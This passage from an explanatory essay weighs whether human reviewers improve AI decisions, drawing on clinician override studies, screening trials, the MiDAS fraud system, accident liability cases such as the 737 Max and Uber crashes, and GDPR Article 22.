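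An upgrade could also have the opposite effect. If the new version makes fewer subtle errors but occasionally refuses a claim because the customer's photograph is upside down, any attentive person can catch the remaining errors. The insurer can't tell in advance whether the reviewer's catch rate will rise or fall, so it has to measure the rate again after each major change to the system.

Froomkin and colleagues warn that removing doctors from diagnosis could create a "diagnostic monoculture", a problem that a daily count of errors would not reveal. Doctors who make their own diagnoses produce some of the data from which later systems learn. Suppose a system consistently misreads one set of symptoms and every hospital acts on its diagnosis. The records may then contain no patients who received a different diagnosis and more successful treatment, so the next system would have no data from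 which to learn the correct diagnosis. An outside observer might not notice the mistake either. This is a reason to keep some doctors making independent diagnoses, though not necessarily to have a doctor approve every AI diagnosis.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the older experiments. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, most of them with AI that predates today's language models. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

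The average combines two opposite results, and the difference matters for the officer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination of people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Losses were also more common in decisions, while gains were more common in creating content. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may not persist with newer systems.

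This pattern has persisted so far. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than either the people or the AI working alone, whichever was better. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task.

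These averages are weaker evidence about the officer than they seem. The experiments include writing and other creative work, and their results vary too much for the average to predict much about any one job. Comparing the combination with whichever of the two scored higher also slightly overstates how good that one is, because part of its lead may be luck. AI agents did nearly all the searching and extracting for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

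### Clinicians compared with the AI alone

Campagner and colleagues come closer to testing human review. They reanalysed seven sets of results in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Their counts can be used to calculate how often the clinicians corrected the AI and how often they wrongly departed from it.

| Task | Clinicians alone correct | AI alone correct | Clinicians with AI correct | Catch rate | False override rate |
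|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart rhythms on ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Possible gut bleeding on video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Inflamed lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |
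| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |

In the first four tasks, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians made its decisions worse. In the last three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern.

The knee study shows why a high catch rate is not enough. The radiologists corrected 203 of the AI's 306 mistakes, a higher rate than the claims officer's, but they also rejected 249 of its 1,242 correct answers. The endoscopists who examined growths in the large bowel had a much lower catch rate, but they still improved on the AI because they corrected 1,199 of its mistakes and rejected only 424 of its correct answers.

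Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's readiness to correct it. That fits the deference in the experiments with wrong recommendations, but it doesn't fit the knee study well. When radiologists there started with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they kept their own answer 238 times out of 284. These reviewers did harm mainly by being stubborn, though making them commit to an answer first may have encouraged this. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, including the knee study.

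All seven systems were wrong between 17 and 30 per cent of the time, far more often than the claims system. These clinicians still had false override rates of 5 to 20 per cent. A reviewer who wrongly changes 5 per cent of correct decisions can't improve on a system with an error rate of 1 per cent, even if she catches every error. In 200 claims, she would correct two decisions and spoil about ten. People would presumably override less if they knew the system was that good, but the drop would have to be very large for their review to reduce errors.

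The GPT-4 trial suggests the same for open-ended work. Sánchez reports that physicians scored 76 per cent with the model's help, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial used written case descriptions, so the model didn't have to question or examine a patient. The physicians could also consult GPT-4 as they liked, so they weren't reviewing a finished diagnosis. Still, a hospital that wanted the best answers to those cases would have done better to use the model's.

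### Breast screening

Radiologists read every scan in the Swedish MASAI trial, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that AI can replace them. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent scans with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. So for most of the women screened with AI, the trial removed only the second of the usual two human readers.

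The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), address the worry that the extra cancers found at screening might be harmless, while dangerous ones are still missed and appear before the next appointment. Sánchez reports that these later cancers affected 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of all the cancers detected at screening or before the next appointment, compared with 73.8 per cent under standard reading. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on survival is unknown.

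A much larger English trial began in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that it tests whether software can replace the second human reader. A good result would support having one person read each scan instead of two, but it would not show what happens when no human reads the scan.

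Sánchez describes a trial of full automation on a narrower medical question, whether people with diabetes have damage to the retina. An AI screened 900 people with no specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2 per cent of those with the condition and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator. With an error rate of roughly one in ten, a good reviewer would have plenty to correct. The case for doing without one is that specialists are scarce, and a specialist's accuracy doesn't help people who never get screened.

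### Driverless cars

A driverless car can't wait for someone to approve each turn of the wheel. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026).

This is strong evidence for letting the software drive. It is less direct evidence against a supervisor, since it compares the software with ordinary drivers, not with the same car under supervision. But a supervisor would often have less than a second to catch a mistake, as Tesla drivers did when Autopilot switched off, and could cause a crash by taking the wheel unnecessarily. She would probably have a low catch rate and a high false override rate.

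The same article describes a failure that the injury record did not show. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A human driver might make the same mistake, but shared software can cause several cars to make it at once. California restricted only freeway driving, and the cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets without human drivers.

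### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan took people out of many decisions made by a system that was not nearly accurate enough. MiDAS, the program its unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud, went live in October 2013 and was much cruder than current AI. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a lawsuit by four of the people it accused, a federal appeals court said the program followed fixed logic trees. For example, it found fraud if someone failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain answers on it. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* adds that a fault in importing data often left the program without the information it needed.

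Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings its computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. Most of the people it cleared had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. People usually cite a larger gap, 93 per cent against 44 per cent, but the 93 per cent comes from an early review of only some of the automated cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

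The gap is still large, but nobody assigned the cases to the two groups at random. The cases that went to an investigator may have been stronger from the start, and the agency's staff had also contacted the people concerned, which could have produced new evidence. If the two groups had been alike, and the investigators had dropped no true accusations, they would have needed to drop about 73 of every 85 false ones to bring the share down to 44 per cent. That is a catch rate of 86 per cent, though the real rate could be far lower.

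The investigators also made one of the system's worst errors. Halfway through the review, the agency explained in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) why it was reversing findings that had involved staff. In 72 per cent of those reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and lost the job in February could seem to have been earning in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, but until then an investigator who followed it could check a case thoroughly and still confirm a false accusation.

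Michigan switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, and the 93 per cent figure became public sixteen months later. An organisation that wants to remove its reviewers needs to know its system's error rate beforehand, because removing them by mistake can do more harm than keeping them by mistake. Suppose the insurer dismisses the officer because it believes its system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but the true rate is 10 per cent. Its customers then face an error rate of 10 per cent instead of the 6.8 per cent they would have had with her. If the insurer keeps her when the system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, they face 2.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, an increase of 1.5 percentage points rather than 3.2.

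## Who is blamed and who pays when a reviewed decision goes wrong

Customers harmed by an insurer's mistakes will want someone to be held responsible. Supporters of human review often assume that this would be the claims officer, and that without her it would be nobody. This can be checked against accidents involving automated machines, because investigators spent years working out who had controlled what, and most of the penalties are public.

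### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. In her account, this protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

Elish thinks this goes beyond ordinary scapegoating, because the rules for a system can produce it even if no one intends it. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to save the plane, the autopilot has still met its standard, so under the rules only the pilot has failed.

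One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and they didn't make a fairly simple correction. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports led with the pilots' mistakes.

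Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about these accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. After a sudden, public accident, by contrast, people look for a culprit before anyone has examined the software.

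Elish studied perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and the two can differ, as they did in the three accidents below. None of these accidents involved an official approving an AI's recommendations, and the ship and the airliner used conventional automation. They are evidence of how blame and costs are divided after an accident, but they don't show how often reviewers suffer for a system's mistakes.

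### The captain of the John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. A year earlier, the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with touch screens. Miller, Rose and colleagues report in ProPublica that the new system raised more than sixty steering alarms that August, most of them false. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had stopped trusting it and often ran it in a backup mode.

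Normally, two sailors each had to press a button before steering could move from one station to another, but the backup mode removed that safeguard. While the crew were transferring control of the ship's speed, somebody accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, because only a small box of green text showed which station had control. Sailors then pressed an emergency button that they believed would send the steering to the stern. It instead gave control to the station where it was pressed, so the steering kept moving between stations.

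Sanchez had chosen the backup mode and rejected advice to put more sailors on watch. But he hadn't chosen the system, and his superiors had waived a requirement to carry a technician trained to maintain it. The manual on board was three years out of date. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) placed the main fault above him. Its report, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to inadequate training and procedures.

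The Navy charged Sanchez with negligent homicide, then withdrew the charge when he agreed to plead guilty to dereliction of duty. According to Stars and Stripes, he received a reprimand, forfeited $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire. The Navy also demoted Jeffery Butler, the chief petty officer responsible for training the crew on the system. Butler had received less than an hour's instruction himself, and the U.S. Naval Institute reports that he wasn't on the bridge at the time. The Navy disciplined several admirals as well, but Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or deploying the system. The Navy chose Northrop Grumman, which had built the system, to install an improved version.

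Sanchez deserved some of this, and he told the court that he was "ultimately responsible". The cost of the damage was divided very differently, and the split had little to do with who had controlled the ship. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that the United States was 80 per cent at fault and the tanker's owner 20 per cent (*In the Matter of Energetic Tank, Inc*, 2024). Each side had to pay its share of the other's losses. The destroyer had suffered $185 million of damage and the tanker only $442,445, so the owner owed the United States about $36.6 million plus interest. TradeWinds quotes the trial judge as acknowledging this "counterintuitive reality". The owner also can't make the United States contribute to whatever it has to pay the sailors and their families, because the government is immune from that claim.

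### The pilots of the 737 Max

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from the single sensor Boeing had designed it to rely on. According to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), a congressional report accused the company of hiding the software's existence from pilots. Courthouse News adds that pilots in a Boeing test took more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, while federal guidelines assumed four.

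The pilots could switch MCAS off, and the crew of the second plane did, but the force of the air on the tail then stopped them turning the wheel that would have brought the nose up. Gates's *Was pilot error a factor in the Boeing 737 Max crashes?* describes an American crew who tried to recover from the same position in a simulator. They managed it with a technique that had been missing from US manuals for decades, but they lost 8,000 feet, and the real plane had never climbed higher than that.

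Boeing's chief executive nevertheless said that the pilots had not "completely" followed the company's procedures, according to UPI's *Boeing CEO*. Two airline pilots, paid by investors with large holdings of Boeing stock, wrote a report calling pilot error the most consequential factor. They had some evidence, since the second crew left the engines at take-off thrust and the first officer had flown for only 361 hours. But Bjorn Fehrm, an aerospace engineer, told Gates that an aircraft must be safe in the hands of the roughly 300,000 pilots worldwide, not only those of a very good pilot on a good day. An insurer should similarly judge its review process by how an ordinary officer performs late in the working day.

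The pilots died with their passengers, but much of the public blame soon shifted to Boeing. The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee blamed the company's design and management, and weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They had obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. A claims officer blamed for wrongly refusing a claim could not count on a similar investigation of the insurer's records.

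Prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA. They tried only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the company avoided a trial by making a deal, broke its terms by failing to set up a proper compliance programme, and made a second deal in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that under the new deal Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

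According to Insurance Journal (2026), the trial judge thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but said he had no authority to reject it. The Fifth Circuit turned down the families' challenge in March 2026, and *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that it refused to reconsider in May. The families had an identifiable company with plenty of money, but they couldn't force it to stand trial.

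### The safety driver in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone behind the wheel. She was on the loop, meaning her job was to watch and take over if necessary.

The NTSB's final report, published in 2019, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving. Vasquez was looking down, distracted by her phone. The NTSB concluded that the immediate cause was her failure to watch the road. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its safety drivers and lack of protection against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of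 people in each car from two to one.

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish predicted, before the case was over, that self-driving cars would create moral crumple zones. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash.

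Vasquez had more control than the 737 pilots did. She could have braked, and an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death or made the crash less severe, so it is reasonable to give her some of the blame. But she had no say in whether the emergency braking worked or whether a colleague sat beside her, and people are bad at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. She was the only person convicted of a crime, and Uber paid the settlement.

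### Four routes to compensation

In each of these accidents, the large sums came from an organisation. The law has several ways to reach one, and they treat a reviewer differently. The details vary between countries, but the main routes are:

| Route | Who pays | What the injured person must usually show | What a reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | The professional or her insurer | She took less care than a competent colleague would, and this caused the harm | Gives the court a person whose care it can judge |
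| An employer's liability for staff | The employer | An employee committed a legal wrong while doing her job | Gives the employer a wrong to answer for |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | A defect in the product caused the harm | May give the manufacturer somebody else to blame |
| An organisation's liability for its own system | The organisation that uses it | It broke a contract, misled someone, or was careless in choosing or running the system | Little, though a real review may show that it took care |

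The family whose flood claim the insurer wrongly refused would mainly use the last route. The insurer promised to pay for flood damage, and it breaks that promise whether an officer or an AI system refused the claim, so the family doesn't have to find out who decided. It would be harder to recover more than the policy was worth, to cover the winter they spent elsewhere. In many US states they would have to show that the insurer had acted unreasonably. The officer's review could then help the insurer if she had read the file, or help the family if a record showed that she approved the refusal in four seconds.

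*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, shows the same route working without a reviewer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

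Air Canada suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the claim was small and, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot, easy to prove. But Moffatt won without anyone having to identify an employee who had approved the chatbot's answer.

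Patients have a harder time claiming professional negligence when no professional reviewed the AI's decision. If a radiologist misses a tumour, a court can compare her work with that of other radiologists. If an AI reads the scan alone, the patient must show that the hospital was careless to rely on it or that the software was defective. Either may require expensive experts. This is the best legal argument for having a reviewer, but the fact that courts know how to judge a radiologist doesn't show that she had much control over the diagnosis.

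### Moving liability outside the loop

Having a human reviewer can also make it harder to win a claim against the company that built the system. Tschider (2024) writes in *Humans Outside the Loop* that companies sometimes put a person in the loop partly for legal protection. Manufacturers have long defended themselves by arguing that the injured person's own mistake contributed to the accident. A company can use this defence more often if it requires customers to supervise its product. For example, a driver who must supervise a partly automated car may also be the person it injures.

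Contracts can protect the developer further by limiting what it will pay if the system fails, disclaiming the usual warranties, or requiring the customer to cover the cost of any lawsuits. The claims insurer might pay the family and then find that it had signed away most of its right to recover the money from the developer, even if the developer caused the error.

Tschider wants a statute that would shift liability from people inside the loop to the people outside it who design, test and govern the system. The statute would combine regulation with a right for injured people to sue. Her main reason is that a reviewer usually doesn't know what decisions an AI can make or how it can malfunction, whereas the people outside the loop choose the data and test the results, so they could have fixed a fault before the reviewer saw it.

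The proposal suits defects that a developer could have found and a reviewer couldn't. It is harder to apply when the organisation using the system causes the problem. Suppose the insurer gives its officer a quota of 200 files a day against the developer's advice. Making the developer pay for what the officer misses would let the insurer keep the savings from the quota. The insurer's managers are also outside the loop, so the law would still have to divide liability between the two companies. A reviewer should also remain responsible for ignoring an obvious warning.

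Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, examines five legal responses to automation and argues that simply adding or removing a person tends to backfire, because it ignores how much the person and the machine depend on each other. Chiodo and colleagues similarly want the law to consider what each arrangement lets the person do, so that it doesn't make her a scapegoat for failures she couldn't control.

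The European Union is about to adopt part of what Tschider wants. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

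Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product also can't reduce its liability to an injured person by showing that someone else's mistake, such as a reviewer's, contributed to the injury. Suppose an AI misses a tumour because of a defect and a careless radiologist approves its report. The patient can claim the whole loss from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the radiologist or her hospital. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It wouldn't help the family whose claim the insurer refused, because their loss is financial.

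A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue companies that had used AI carelessly. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The law would probably have done little for people harmed by reviewed decisions. Its preamble said it didn't need to cover cases where an AI only advised a person who then made the decision, because the harm could be traced to a human act. That reasoning leaves out cases where the person approves the AI's advice without checking it.

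### Whether liability makes reviewers more careful

Even if the reviewer can't pay much, the threat of consequences might make her a better reviewer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a mild version of this threat in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. The researchers made some students accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for either their response speed or one part of the task. A control group was not accountable for anything.

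The students who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance missed fewer of the events that the aid had missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for other things didn't reduce these mistakes, which suggests that measuring reviewers' speed, as Cigna did, won't reduce them either.

An earlier experiment by the same group had a less encouraging result. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no clear difference, though pilots who felt more accountable for how they worked with the automation made fewer errors. Professionals may already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them. A lawsuit is also very different from having to justify your performance to a researcher, because it may come years later and most patients with a wrong diagnosis never sue.

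The standard by which the reviewer expects to be judged also matters. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the psychological research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people who know what answer their audience wants tend to give that answer. They think harder when they don't know the audience's views and expect it to care about accuracy and how they reached their decision. If the officer believes that a court or her manager will ask only why she disagreed with the AI, being accountable may make her more likely to agree with it.

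Mock-jury experiments suggest that doctors have some reason to fear overruling an AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. About 73 per cent sided against the radiologist when an AI had found the brain bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed the same bleed too. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79 and 64 per cent.

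Some of that difference is fair, because a doctor who dismisses a warning has passed up a chance to look again. But the jurors saw only a case in which the warning was right. When an AI raises many false alarms, even a careful radiologist will sometimes dismiss a correct warning. Jurors tended to be more lenient when told how often such alarms were false, so a hospital that measures its system's error rates may help its doctors as well as its patients.

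*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports another experiment, in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. If the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. If the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Participants read short scenarios, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so a real trial might come out differently.

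Liability matters most when a doctor thinks the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI marks 100 spots that a radiologist considers harmless, and two are cancers. If she orders more tests for all 100 patients, 98 will have tests they didn't need, but they are unlikely to sue her. If she dismisses all the spots, the two patients with cancer may sue, and the record will show that the AI was right and she overruled it. The tests are worth doing if delaying two diagnoses would do more harm than 98 unnecessary tests, but fear of a lawsuit gives her a reason to order them either way.

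Liability can therefore lead the same doctor both to read a scan more carefully and to defer to the AI when her own judgement is correct. To encourage careful reading without encouraging deference, a court or hospital would have to examine how she reached her decision, whether or not she agreed with the AI.

### Whether the law needs a reviewer in each case

The family can be compensated without anyone being found morally to blame, as long as some party owes them the money and has it. The insurer meets both conditions, while the officer probably couldn't pay for the house even if a court ordered her to. The law can make the insurer responsible for its system's decisions without settling the question of moral blame.

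Preventing the next mistake also depends mostly on people other than the operator. Before the 737 Max could fly again, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS use two sensors, a change no pilot could have made. After the McCain collision, the NTSB addressed its recommendations to the Navy, which planned to install physical throttles and simpler screens on its destroyers. Punishing Sanchez may have warned other captains to train their crews and post enough sailors on watch, but those captains couldn't redesign the controls.

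A reviewer is legally useful where the law gives her a personal duty, as it does for lawyers. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations. A reviewer's recorded reasons may also help an injured person prove a case. For that purpose, a log showing what evidence the system used and which version was running would often help more than a reviewer's signature, provided the injured person can obtain it.

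Having an identifiable company to pursue is not always enough. Boeing could pay and could change its aircraft, but it also had the means to negotiate its way out of a trial. The tanker's owner couldn't make the US government contribute, and an AI developer may have limited its liability by contract or gone bankrupt. Remedies include compulsory insurance, rights to evidence, and limits on the liability that contracts can exclude. Adding a reviewer would solve none of these problems and would give the company another person to blame.

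## What the law counts as real human involvement

An insurer may want a claims officer even if she gives it little protection from lawsuits, because European data protection law can treat a decision differently when a person took part in it. If the claims system refuses the family's claim by itself, the insurer needs a specific legal ground for automating the decision and usually has to let the family appeal to a person. These requirements don't apply if the officer really took part in the decision.

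Lawmakers have regulated human involvement in two ways. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it set conditions for decisions that a machine makes alone, so a court first has to establish whether a person took part. The EU's AI Act instead requires organisations to oversee certain risky systems effectively, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. The difference matters most when a review is a sham. The GDPR then treats the decision as the machine's alone, which may still be lawful, whereas failing to arrange proper oversight is itself a breach of the AI Act.

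### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to pay for a flooded house would almost certainly count. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation can automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

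If "solely" were read literally, the insurer could avoid Article 22 by having the officer click once on each file. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent that in guidance they revised in February 2018. They said that an organisation can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and that someone who routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

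An officer can have authority without competence, for example if she may overrule the system but doesn't understand flood exclusions. If she understands them but needs her manager's permission for every override, she is competent but has very little authority.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with these questions in April 2023, in a case drivers brought against Uber. The company had closed their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its risk team had reviewed the cases and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. An insurer in the same position would therefore need evidence of what its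 officers do, which a second signature on each refusal wouldn't provide.

### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some decisions that a person formally makes. The German credit agency SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision and that the score was only preparation for it.

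The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have a right to question the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score, but not SCHUFA, which did.

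The judgment limits how much a human reviewer can help an organisation that buys its scores from another company. Suppose the insurer pays an outside company to rate claims for fraud, and the officer refuses nearly every claim with a high fraud rating. The outside company may then be making automated decisions, even though the officer signs the refusals.

But the Court didn't define "strongly", and how often officers agree with the rating would be a poor measure, because careful reviewers also agree with an accurate rating nearly all the time. If agreement alone were the test, then as the rating improved, more decisions would count as automated even though an officer had reviewed them properly. A better test would be whether the officer would have departed from the rating if the file had given her a good reason, though that is much harder to prove from the records.

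### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The proposal reworded the article as a permission for organisations to make significant decisions automatically where one of the three exceptions applied. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

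The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, first produced a compromise text that appeared to remove this change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that text, but a second one in April brought back a narrower version of the change. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes this version as keeping both the individual's right and the prohibition with limited exceptions. The point about contracts moved to a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no rights or duties by itself.

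The Council of the EU's June draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept that recital. Under the recital, an organisation may automate a decision that a person could also have made, but if several automated methods work equally well, it should use the least intrusive one.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree.

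If the June wording survives, an insurer will find it easier to defend automatic refusals. A customer can now argue that automation isn't necessary for the contract, because the insurer has officers who could decide the claim. The recital would weaken that argument. It would also give the insurer less reason to pretend that its officers decide claims. The customer could still demand that a person look at the refusal.

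### The UK's change to permission with safeguards

The UK has already gone further. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment of new guidance, describes a move from prohibition to safeguards. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically without fitting them into one of Article 22's three exceptions. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, an opinion article written while Parliament was considering the change, described it as a material relaxation of the rules.

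The insurer still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the family's data. As safeguards, it must also give them information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The rules are tighter for sensitive data, such as information about health. According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, an organisation can base an automated decision on such data only in three situations:

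- the person has explicitly consented;
- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and a condition about substantial public interest also applies;
- the law requires or authorises the decision, and the same kind of public-interest condition applies.

If the woman who reported her flood late because she was in hospital sent in the hospital's letter, these rules would apply to her claim. The insurer might then have to give her claim to an officer, even if it automates all the others.

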